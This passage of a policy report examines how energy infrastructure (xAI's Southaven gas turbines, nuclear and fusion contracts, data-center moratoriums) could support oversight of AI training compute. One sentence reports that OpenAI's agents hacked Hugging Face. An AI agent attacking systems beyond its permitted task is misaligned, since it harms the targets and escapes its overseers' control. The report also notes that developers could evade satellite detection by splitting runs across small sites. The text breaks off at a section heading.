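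The court refused the Justice Department's request in October. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30, Judge Debra Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She found that the turbines are not mobile sources and that Mississippi's contrary view doesn't bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

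Mississippi has continued to support the plant. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* that the state's permit board upheld its approval of the 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on November 9 and 10. State regulators have been less lenient about water. *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026) describes alleged violations at the company's Southaven sites.

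### What on-site power hides and what it exposes

A data center that makes all its own electricity has no utility bill, so it would not show up in a search of utility records for undeclared computing. It needs no grid connection study, and NERC's proposed register would leave it out. A grid operator cannot curtail its supply. Many sites, including Colossus 1, use both grid and on-site power, so the utility's meter measures only part of their load.

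A gas plant is conspicuous in other ways, though. The July order gives the exact capacity of each turbine, which is more than most utilities publish about their largest customers. It also requires xAI to send the state continuous temperature and pressure readings from 14 of the turbines every two weeks, and these readings help show when a turbine is running. Interstate pipeline companies must post daily the gas volumes scheduled for delivery at each point, so anyone can estimate how much power a plant with its own delivery point is producing. A plant on a local gas network would be harder to track.

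Turbines also give off heat, exhaust and noise, so neighbors notice them and often have reason to complain. Opponents of the Southaven plant hired lawyers and arranged flights over it, whereas utilities have little incentive to look for AI training. Other power sources might be less obvious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government could perhaps power a secret site with one.

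These signs help an overseer find a site and estimate its size, but they don't show what the chips are doing. Distinguishing training from inference would still require a meter behind the turbines or access to the computers.

### Estimating capacity from images and permits

Epoch AI maintains a public catalog of frontier data centers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), researchers find candidate sites in public sources, then check the details against permits, company documents and satellite images. Cooling equipment is especially informative because almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat the site must remove. The catalog focuses on large sites, and those it has identified house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

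*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates power capacity from floor area, using mapped building outlines and aerial images. Sources of error in this method include old images, addresses that point to the wrong building on a campus, and sites too new to appear on a map.

The NAACP's case allows a check on an estimate of this kind, because the state later published the real inventory. The plaintiffs combined emails from xAI's consultant with aerial and satellite images, which showed 27 turbines as late as April 7, 2026. They then multiplied the number of each type by its output:

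(14 × 13) + (1 × 25) + (4 × 22) + (5 × 25) + (3 × 25) = 495 MW

According to the dates in the order, xAI had 37 turbines with an expected output of 805 MW that day, so the estimate was 39% too low. The estimated output per turbine was nearly right and accounts for only 10 MW of the error. The other 300 MW came from omitting ten turbines that had arrived in the previous two weeks. They may have been parked elsewhere or not yet set up when the satellite passed, and the complaint did say "at least" 27. Still, 310 MW is enough for a training run of about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days with H100s, twelve times the FRONTIER threshold. An overseer who relied on satellite images would need new ones every few days during a rapid expansion, or a rule requiring the company to report each turbine before it arrived.

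Capacity can also overstate use. A thermal image from October 31, 2025, when the plant had 18 turbines, showed at least nine running, five small and four large. Together those nine could produce about 150 to 185 MW, half or less of the plant's capacity. A single image can't show whether this was typical.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can readily spot sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They allow less for cooling than Parshall does. A site that size usually has rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which would look strange beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

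The estimated limit depends on one analysis, in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, so the true limit could be somewhat different. The estimate also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If someone deliberately hid a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, it might go undetected.

A 10^26 FLOP run over 90 days on H100s needs about 26 MW, so a single site that size should be visible from space unless its owner disguises it. A developer could avoid detection by splitting the run among several sites of less than 10 MW each.

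### Who profits from on-site power

xAI is an extreme case of a common strategy. In early 2026 the energy-data firm Cleanview counted 46 planned US data centers, with a combined capacity of about 56,000 MW, that intended to generate at least some of their own power. This was roughly 30% of all planned capacity. Developers will probably cancel or shrink many of these projects, so the figure says more about their intentions than about how much on-site power is running.

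On-site turbines are attractive mainly because they can supply power sooner than a grid connection. Gaffney cites Cleanview's estimate that an AI data center brings in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, so waiting years for the grid is very expensive. *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes developers turning even to refurbished jet engines, including eight that xAI has installed.

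Turbine makers gain the most directly. Southaven's temporary fleet included 34 of GE's TM2500 turbines, which are based on a jet engine, as well as 21 Mitsubishi units and 14 from Caterpillar's Solar Turbines. Gas producers gain a steady customer. The 1,200 MW permanent plant would burn around 260 million cubic feet of gas a day at full output, assuming an efficiency of about 36%, which is typical of turbines like these. That is about 0.25% of US production and would cost roughly $350 million a year at $3.50 per million British thermal units. Some pipeline companies have gone into the power business. Williams, one of the largest, is building gas plants for a Meta data center in Ohio.

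These companies would all have reason to oppose a cap on AI computing, but some would lose more than others. The owner of a trailer-mounted turbine can move it to another customer, and turbines are in short supply. A pipeline company that has built a line to one campus can't move it, so it would depend on a long-term contract that the developer had to honor even if the chips stopped running.

### Did air-quality law limit computing?

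So far it has done little to limit computing at Colossus 2. The number of turbines nearly quadrupled in the first year, and almost half of them arrived after the NAACP sued. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Musk expected one of the six new data centers planned for the area to start operating by the end of November and another in December. If xAI keeps to the July schedule, it can still run 42 temporary turbines with a total capacity of 1,200 MW at the start of 2027, in addition to any permanent ones that are ready.

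The law changed xAI's equipment. The company fitted 14 turbines with advanced pollution controls, and it must retire the temporary fleet by July 2027 and meet strict emission limits at the permanent plant. But an air permit limits pollution, so a company with cleaner turbines can generate more electricity, and do more computing, within the same limit.

Penalties may not deter xAI much either. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation, xAI would owe up to $3.4 million a day. At Cleanview's rate, 495 MW would bring in about $14 million to $16 million a day. A site used mainly for training probably earns less at first, but a company racing to build a better model might still consider the fines worth paying.

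An injunction would be much more powerful. The NAACP has asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI has the required permits, and such an order could shut down a large part of Colossus 2 within days. This is the closest anyone in the case has come to a way of shutting off the computing, and private citizens can seek an injunction even when the state and federal governments support the developer. But they can use it only against pollution, and xAI could end the dispute by getting permits or connecting to the grid.

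### Exempting on-site power from utility rules

Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act, introduced in January 2026, would exempt new power suppliers that stay off the grid from most federal electricity regulation. A reasonable argument for this is that an isolated plant can't destabilize the grid and spares other customers the cost of new lines and power plants. Harress reports that Entergy, a utility in the South, acknowledged in October that ordinary customers could pay part of a roughly $20 billion power build-out for a Meta data center in Louisiana.

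The exemption would weaken AI oversight if it depended on utility rules. Developers who wanted to avoid registration or curtailment could build off the grid, and the largest ones are best able to afford it. Congress could prevent this by basing coverage on the capacity of a site's computing equipment, whatever its power source, as EIA's proposed survey does. It could also make the exemption conditional on a meter at the generators, advance notice of new turbines and a way to shut off both the gas and any backup power.

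## Nuclear and fusion companies that sell to AI developers

xAI built its own gas plant because it wanted power quickly. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have also signed long contracts with companies that own nuclear reactors or hope to build new kinds. These sellers have a lot riding on AI demand. They also work under one of the strictest licensing systems in American industry, so they might be less alarmed than other power companies if their customers needed licenses too.

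### Contracts with existing reactors

The main contracts for existing plants run for 17 to 20 years.

| Seller and plant | Buyer | Power (MW) | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talen, Susquehanna (Pennsylvania) | Amazon | Up to 1,920 | Under way, full volume by 2032 |
| Vistra, Perry and Davis-Besse (Ohio) | Meta | 2,176 | From December 2026 and December 2027 |
| Vistra, Comanche Peak (Texas) | Amazon | 1,200 | From late 2027, full volume by 2032 |
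| Constellation, Clinton (Illinois) | Meta | 1,121 | From June 2027 |
| Constellation, Crane (Pennsylvania) | Microsoft | 835 | From the second half of 2027 |

Of these, only Talen's sale to Amazon was clearly delivering power before December 2026. The sale began as a 300 MW arrangement at a data center beside the plant, according to POWER Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. The companies moved it onto the public grid after FERC refused to let them expand the direct connection. World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* (2026) reports that Vistra expected its deliveries from Perry to start in December 2026.

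The first four contracts cover about 6,400 MW from reactors that were already running. They change who pays for the electricity but add almost nothing to the supply, so other customers have to find power elsewhere. Vistra argues that the contracts will keep its plants open for decades. This is plausible for Perry and Davis-Besse. Nuclear News' *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026) reports that a previous owner had planned to close both early.

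Developers are also paying for uprates, upgrades that let an existing reactor produce more power. Meta will buy 433 MW of uprates from Vistra, the first due in 2031 and the last by 2034. Constellation signed two more 20-year contracts in the fall of 2026, supporting 890 MW of uprates for Google and 190 MW for Amazon (Walton 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the Google deal at $4.3 billion.

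Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, next to the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. It closed in 2019, and Constellation agreed in 2024 to restart it for Microsoft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Microsoft promised to buy as much power as the plant produces. PJM warned that the upgrades needed to connect the plant to the grid could take until 2031, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks regulator's help for 2027 plant restart*. To avoid this delay, Constellation asked to use the grid rights of another of its plants, near Philadelphia. World Nuclear News reports in *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) that FERC approved the transfer of 760 MW of those rights.

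### Power promised for the 2030s

Meta's three agreements of January 2026 could support up to 6,600 MW by 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*. Vistra's plants, including capacity upgrades, account for about 2,600 MW. The other 4,000 MW depends on reactors from two startups, Oklo and TerraPower, neither of which has yet run a commercial plant.

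Nuclear News' *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026) reports that, under its deal with Meta, Oklo plans up to 1,200 MW in Ohio, starting as early as 2030. That would take 16 of its Aurora reactors at their current size of 75 MW. Oklo has changed the planned size several times since 2016, when it was 1.5 MW. TerraPower could build up to eight reactors, the first around 2032, at sites the companies had not chosen when they announced the deal.

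Meta is paying Oklo for some of the electricity in advance. Oklo (2026) announced in November that the money was helping it buy uranium fuel for up to five reactors, with deliveries from 2029. The advance payment makes the deal a firmer commitment than a letter of intent, but the fuel would supply fewer than a third of the reactors planned for Ohio.

Google and Amazon made similar deals in October 2024. Google agreed to buy 500 MW from small reactors that Kairos Power hopes to build between 2030 and 2035. Amazon invested in X-energy and set a goal of bringing 5,000 MW of X-energy reactors online by 2039, beginning with a plant in Washington state.

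Fusion is further off. A fusion plant would get energy by joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones, and no company has yet generated more electricity this way than its machine consumed. Microsoft signed the first commercial contract for fusion power in 2023, for 50 MW from the startup Helion. Google has since agreed to buy 200 MW from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which it has also invested in. Commonwealth expects to open its first commercial plant in the early 2030s.

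Helion promised to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company has removed that prediction from its website and now promises only "initial operations" that year. Helion's public affairs director acknowledged in the summer that the plant would not reach 50 MW in 2028. She said the contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of that year, which may not mean supplying any electricity.

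Some physicists doubt that Helion's design can work at all. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like the company's current prototype probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner questioned Helion's assumption that the fuel's ions can stay much hotter than its electrons. Helion replies that it can recover electricity more efficiently than in older estimates and can finish the reaction before the ions cool.

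Even so, OpenAI has discussed buying power from Helion. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* (2026) describes a framework for 5,000 MW by 2030 and 50,000 MW by 2035. Supplying 5,000 MW would take about 100 of Helion's reactors, or 800 if that is only the 12.5% of Helion's production that the framework initially allots to OpenAI. An overseer estimating AI computing in 2030 could reasonably leave out the fusion contracts.

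### What a power contract shows an overseer

The sellers are mostly public companies that tell investors about large contracts, so an overseer can learn years in advance how much power a developer expects to take. Amazon, for example, expects to take 840 to 1,200 MW from Talen in 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 MW in 2032. With 1,920 MW, a developer could do roughly 70 to 140 times the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, depending on its chips.

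Sellers sometimes don't name the buyer. When Vistra announced the Comanche Peak contract in September 2025, it described the buyer only as a "large, investment-grade company," and it identified Amazon later. According to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026), Constellation signed contracts for about 920 MW in the second quarter of 2026 but named only Walmart, which is taking 176 MW. Some of the other buyers may have no connection to AI.

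An AI regulator also can't tell from a contract where the computing takes place. Amazon can use Talen's power at any of its sites in Pennsylvania and shift it between them. If a reactor stops, Talen can supply the electricity from its other plants. Stopping the reactor or cancelling the contract would therefore leave the data centers running on power from the grid. To switch off a site, the regulator would have to work through the local utility or the site's owner, and the nuclear company couldn't do much to help.

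### Altman's interests and other ownership ties

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, became chairman of both Oklo and Helion in 2015 (Fortune, 2026). He took Oklo public in 2024 by merging it with an investment company he had backed. He stepped down as its chairman in April 2025, partly so that Oklo could explore a deal with OpenAI, but remained a shareholder, according to *Sam Altman Steps Down as Oklo Chairman*.

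Sam Altman's stake in Helion is probably more important. Axios (2024) put his investment at $375 million, the largest he had made personally. He left Helion's board on March 23, 2026, as the company and OpenAI began to explore working together. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026) reports that he kept a financial interest and said he would take no part in negotiating a deal. He would still gain if OpenAI's business made Helion more valuable. In a May letter, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked him for documents about how OpenAI handles such conflicts of interest, but made no finding against him.

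Altman called for regulation of AI while he chaired both energy companies, although someone with his investments might be expected to oppose limits on it. In May 2023, he told a Senate hearing that the government should license AI development above a certain level of capability. The same month, he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international authority for the most advanced systems and wrote that tracking computing and energy use could help make it workable. Two years later, a few weeks after stepping down at Oklo, he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. His views evidently changed for reasons other than his role at Oklo.

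Other investors also have mixed interests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has invested in Helion and is one of the largest funders of AI safety research.

The federal government has ties to these companies too. Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board until the Senate confirmed him, according to Hart Energy's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman to Step Down as Oklo Chairman*. His department later chose three Oklo projects for a program to speed up test reactors, though this isn't by itself evidence of favoritism.

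*USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department plans to invest $175 million in Helion. All three AI bills in Congress would put their new regulator in the same department. If the investment makes the department a shareholder, it would own part of a company whose prospects depend on customers the department would regulate.

### What a cap on training would cost Talen

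Talen's contract with Amazon is the easiest to study because the company has published a revenue estimate. It expects up to $1.4 billion a year at the full 1,920 MW. A year has 8,760 hours, so the estimate implies a price of about $83 per megawatt-hour:

1,920 MW × 8,760 hours × $83 = $1.4 billion a year

This price is for the early 2030s and includes annual increases of 2% from 2028. At the same price, the minimum of 840 MW that Amazon is due to take in 2029 comes to about $610 million a year.

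A cap on large training runs could threaten some of this, depending on what Amazon did with its chips. If Amazon moved them to inference, Talen would lose nothing. Talen could lose some of it if large training runs used, say, 20% of the power and nothing replaced them (Amazon doesn't publish the real share), or if the cap made investors so pessimistic that Amazon stopped building in 2029, with its use at 840 MW.

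Talen could sell the unused power to someone else, so its loss would depend on the wholesale price. The table shows the loss at assumed prices of $60 and $40 per megawatt-hour, before any compensation from Amazon.

| Effect of the cap | Power Amazon no longer takes | Annual sales lost | Loss after resale at $60 | Loss after resale at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips move to inference | None | None | None | None |
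| Large training runs end and nothing replaces them | 384 MW | $280 million | $77 million | $145 million |
| Construction stops in 2029 | 1,080 MW | $785 million | $218 million | $407 million |

Amazon would also have to compensate Talen. The contract sets minimum volumes that rise until 2032, and if Amazon takes less than the minimum, it pays the difference between the contract price and the market price. If Talen received this payment in full, it would lose almost nothing in any of these cases.

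But the contract caps the payment, and the companies haven't published the cap. Amazon is most likely to reach it if data-center construction stops across the industry, because wholesale prices would then fall just as Amazon cut its purchases. The contract therefore protects well against trouble at one customer, but less well against a policy that affects all of them.

A halt in construction would also hurt Talen's other business. Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026) reports that long-term contracts, including Amazon's, now account for 40% of the company's gross margin through 2036. The rest depends largely on market prices. If the wholesale price fell from $60 to $40 per megawatt-hour, Talen would take in $175 million less a year for every 1,000 MW it sold at that price around the clock. Vistra has a similar concern because it hopes to sell up to 3,200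 MW more of its nuclear capacity under long-term contracts.

The startups are much more exposed, because nearly all their expected income depends on plants they haven't built. At Talen's price, Helion's contract with Microsoft would bring in only about $36 million a year at full output. Investors value Helion at $15.5 billion, so they must expect it to sell far more power than the contract covers. A cap that slowed the growth of AI could make it hard for such a company to raise money, even if every existing data center kept running.

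### What the sellers have done in politics

None of these sellers appears to have taken a public position on AI oversight. Constellation, Vistra, Talen, Oklo, TerraPower, Kairos, X-energy, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion have made no known statement for or against a compute threshold, a cap on training or the licensing of AI models, and none is known to have testified to Congress or spent campaign money on the subject.

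The companies' silence isn't strong evidence that they are neutral. Congress hasn't voted on a cap on AI computing, so they have had little reason to speak, and they may be content to let their customers do it. Federal lobbying reports wouldn't settle the question either, because a company has to disclose the subjects and bills it lobbied on and roughly how much it spent in total, but not which side it took.

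The sellers have publicly criticized delays in connecting data centers. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, told investors in August 2026 that existing power plants should serve the first wave of data centers. If each one had to wait for new power plants, he said, "we might as well hand over the keys to China." He was talking about electricity rules, but opponents of a cap on AI training could easily use the same argument.

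Trade associations have also sought faster connections. In April 2025, two groups that represent independent generators asked FERC to start a 90-day settlement process to remove barriers to data centers at power plants. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, complained that PJM's rules discouraged such projects. Talen feared that new rules might be too rigid and disagreed with the generators' groups about them, but it also wanted to keep the option of selling directly to a data center.

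Politicians from both parties support the nuclear deals. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, a Republican, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, praised Meta's contracts with Vistra, citing jobs, local revenue and new power for the grid. The sellers wouldn't need to lobby very hard against a cap on AI computing if officials in these states already saw it as a threat to a local power plant.

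### Faster licensing for reactors

The federal government has cited AI's demand for power as a reason to approve reactors faster. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, to set an 18-month deadline for deciding on applications to build and operate new ones. In a second order, he told the Energy Department to authorize test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of running three by July 4, 2026. These reactors don't need an NRC license.

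A third order directed the Energy Department to designate AI data centers at its sites, and the reactors that power them, as critical defense facilities where appropriate. This could make it harder for an AI regulator to justify shutting down a facility that another part of the government had declared essential to defense.

The test-reactor program has moved quickly. Patel (2026) reports in *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* that five reactors had sustained a chain reaction by early August. Oklo's reactor is meant for producing isotopes and won't power a data center. It shows that a company can build a small reactor quickly under the new rules, but running a commercial plant for decades is much harder.

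Restarting closed plants has probably been a faster way to add electricity. The three restart projects have a combined capacity of 2,250 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*. *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) presents them as a model of regulatory speed. The NRC and the Energy Department issued a joint environmental assessment of the Crane restart in September and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

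The Energy Department has also made Constellation a $1 billion loan for Crane. The department's summary of the loan, *EDF Project*, lists "helping to win the AI race" among the project's benefits. A cap on AI training would undercut one of the government's reasons for making the loan. Constellation would probably still repay it, since Microsoft has promised to buy the power and Constellation has many other plants.

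Reactor licensing wouldn't give the government much control over AI computing. The NRC can refuse a license on national security or public safety grounds, which sound broader than FERC's concern with prices and reliability, but its reviews deal with the dangers of reactors and nuclear material. A company training a model in another county is only buying electricity. In addition, most of the power AI developers will buy in the next few years will come from reactors that already have licenses.

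### Would nuclear companies accept licensed customers?

Nuclear companies are used to needing government permission and being inspected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and owners need its approval for many kinds of changes. In 2022 the NRC denied Oklo's first license application, yet the company went public two years later. Executives with this experience may not see an AI license as a disaster. They might even prefer a licensed customer, because a regulator that had already reviewed the customer's plans would be less likely to shut it down without warning.

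Familiarity with licensing doesn't necessarily make a company like it, though. The nuclear industry has spent years asking for quicker and cheaper reviews, and the companies seeking new reactors benefit from the 2025 orders. Unlike with their own licenses, these companies also couldn't do anything to earn an AI developer's license. If a developer lost its license, the power company would bear part of the loss from a violation it didn't commit.

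We have no direct evidence of how the sellers would react to a cap, so their finances are probably the best guide. Owners of existing reactors with long contracts could tolerate a cap that stopped the largest training runs but let data centers keep running inference. They would have good reason to fight a cap that halted data center construction, because it would lower the price of their uncontracted power and might use up the compensation their customers owe. Oklo and Helion would probably oppose both kinds of cap, since they need investors to believe in rapid growth for many years.

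A government could reduce this opposition by making the AI license require a developer to keep paying for contracted power if a regulator stopped its training run. The license could also require collateral in case the developer couldn't pay. The power company would then lose little from enforcement. The developer would bear more of the cost and would probably fight the license harder, but it would also have a stronger reason to follow the rules.

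## The campaign to halt data-center construction

Nuclear and gas companies profit when AI developers buy more electricity, but households in the same markets may face higher bills. Anger about those bills has helped turn scattered local disputes into a campaign to stop new data centers. New York has paused permits for large sites, more than 300 local governments have adopted halts, and a bill in Congress would freeze construction nationwide until the country has new AI laws. Many supporters care more about electricity or noise than about what AI models can do, so it isn't clear how much the campaign would help a government that wanted to limit AI training.

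### How power bills became an AI issue

The steepest price rise came in PJM's territory. Every power plant that wins a place in a PJM capacity auction gets the same price, so a modest increase in demand can make all of the region's capacity more expensive. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Utilities passed the increase on to customers, and household bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% in June 2025.

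PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the auction without data centers and attributed $9.3 billion of its $14.7 billion cost to them. It attributed another $7.3 billion and $6.5 billion to them in the next two auctions, for a total of $23.1 billion, or about 49% of the cost of all three. The estimates include demand from data centers that PJM expected but that hadn't opened, some of which may never open.

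Others blame a lack of supply. PJM has pointed to closures of coal and gas plants, caused partly by state policies, while governors and renewable-energy developers blame PJM for taking years to connect new plants. PJM had also lowered its estimate of how much gas plants could contribute in extreme weather. These explanations are compatible with the market monitor's. In a tight market, either more plants or fewer data centers would bring the price down sharply, so the shares assigned to different causes can add up to more than 100%.

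The case against data centers is weaker nationally. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared states from 2019 to 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand grew more, because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. They attributed more of the increases to wildfires, storms, gas prices and spending on power lines. That period ended before PJM's shortage began, so it may be a poor guide to the next few years. Virginia's legislative audit commission concluded in 2024 that data centers had paid their share so far, but their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

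Mother Jones (2026) describes opposition to data centers and high bills as a factor in the fall 2025 elections in Virginia and Georgia. The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025. Mitch Jones, its policy director, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea at first, but within months other groups had signed on and Senator Bernie Sanders had taken it up.

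### What the moratorium bill would stop

Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, on March 25. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House version, H.R. 9442, followed on June 24, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026).

The Senate bill's 20 MW threshold applies only to some sites. Any site a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale" counts as an AI data center whatever its size, and the bill doesn't define "at scale." Other sites count if their peak load is above 20 MW and they either use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to one server rack. Two H100 servers in a rack, each rated at 10.2 kW, would just reach that level. Connected sites under common ownership count as one, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by dividing a campus.

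In *Pausing isn't policy*, published in Asterisk, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that this definition would also cover ordinary cloud and business data centers. She notes that AI made up only about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025.

From the day the bill became law, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center, and work on half-finished sites would have to stop. The bill has no provision for ratepayers who are already paying for power lines to those sites. It also doesn't define "upgrading", and since its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, the ban might prevent a company from replacing old chips with new ones.

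Existing sites could keep running, with no limit on how much computing they used for training.

### What would end the halt

Construction could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws that met the bill's conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The government would have to review and approve AI products before release to ensure they were safe and effective and didn't threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity." Congress would also have to adopt policies to prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise anyone's electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

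The condition on AI safety is very general. The bill doesn't name a regulator, set a compute threshold or describe any test that a model would have to pass. Like the MONITOR Act, the condition concerns the release of models, so a law could satisfy it and still let a company train a dangerous model and use it internally. A later Congress could also repeal the halt without meeting any of the conditions, because a statute can't prevent a later one from changing it.

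The bill does more for monitoring. The Energy Department would have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, including its energy use, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. EIA's proposed survey would keep the same kind of information confidential. But the bill's reports would not have to include the number of chips or the share of electricity that goes to training.

The export provision is probably the most drastic part. The Commerce Department would have to block shipments of chips and computers for AI data centers, or other large-scale AI use, to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover safety, wealth sharing, union labor and community vetoes. It seems unlikely that any country has all of them, so the provision would at first ban almost all US exports of AI chips.

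### Support in Congress

Nearly a month after Sanders introduced his bill, it had no cosponsors, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called a moratorium "idiocy," arguing that China would move faster. A moratorium still had little support in Congress at the start of July, Siegel and Portuondo reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026).

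Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was an important exception. *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026) reported his support on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House bill. In July he threatened to pursue a halt if Democrats won the House and AI still lacked guardrails (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, so Pallone will probably soon chair one of the committees that would consider the bill.

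On November 17, Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference at the Capitol where current and incoming House Democrats called for Congress to pass the bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) names Jim McGovern (an original cosponsor), Chellie Pingree, and members-elect Adam Hamawy and Will Lawrence. Pingree complained about energy costs, pollution and the grid. Patteson and Merino reported the next day that the committee's current Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, remained firmly opposed.

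By then, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had become the first Republican senator to call for a national halt. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guaranteed that electricity rates would not increase, according to a Washington Examiner article copied on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. Hawley also worries about AI itself. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) notes that he opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. But Congress could meet his condition for ending the halt with an electricity law that does not address AI safety.

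A national halt is unlikely to become law soon. President Trump's administration promotes data centers, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. On December 1, 2026, the House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that Oil and Gas Watch expects to speed up data-center construction.

### State and local halts

Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a statewide halt on July 14, 2026. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that her order pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of their effects, which Hochul expects to take about a year. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, projects with complete applications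 can continue, and the order doesn't affect local permits or sites used mainly for research, education, medicine or manufacturing.

Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State* reports that New York had nearly 12,000 MW of data-center requests in its grid queue in May. But the state had not attracted the largest data centers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so a halt was easier to impose there than it would be in Virginia or Texas, although Texas has paused new grid connections during its audit.

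By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that California communities had passed or proposed since June. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes four local halts.

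| City | What the halt covers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Boise, Idaho | "Mega data centers" within the city | From November 10, 2026 |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Rezoning and building-permit applications | Until June 30, 2027 |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Large data centers, while the city writes rules | 135 days, passed on October 20, 2026 |
| Marshalltown, Iowa | Data-center applications | Four months from August 2026 |

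Boise had no applications for such a site when it acted. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes a wider trend of governments restricting data centers before anyone proposes one.

So far, these halts have delayed little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that of 21,000 MW of projects in areas with more than 300 local moratoriums, only about 2,300 MW would probably be delayed. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the rest were unaffected because the rules did not cover their site, permit or timeline. SemiAnalysis expected 38,000 MW to come online in 2027. Its count of delays leaves out a pause by Texas' environmental agency, so the full effect could be larger.

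Local opposition also blocks or delays projects without a moratorium. Mother Jones cites an estimate that it stalled or canceled $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. INET's *One Affordability Battle After Another* reports that former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who co-chairs an industry coalition, warned Chandler, Arizona, to accept data centers or face federal intervention. The city council rejected the proposed data center 7–0. Some developers who lose such votes presumably build elsewhere, so the value of blocked projects overstates the loss of computing.

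### Who is in the coalition

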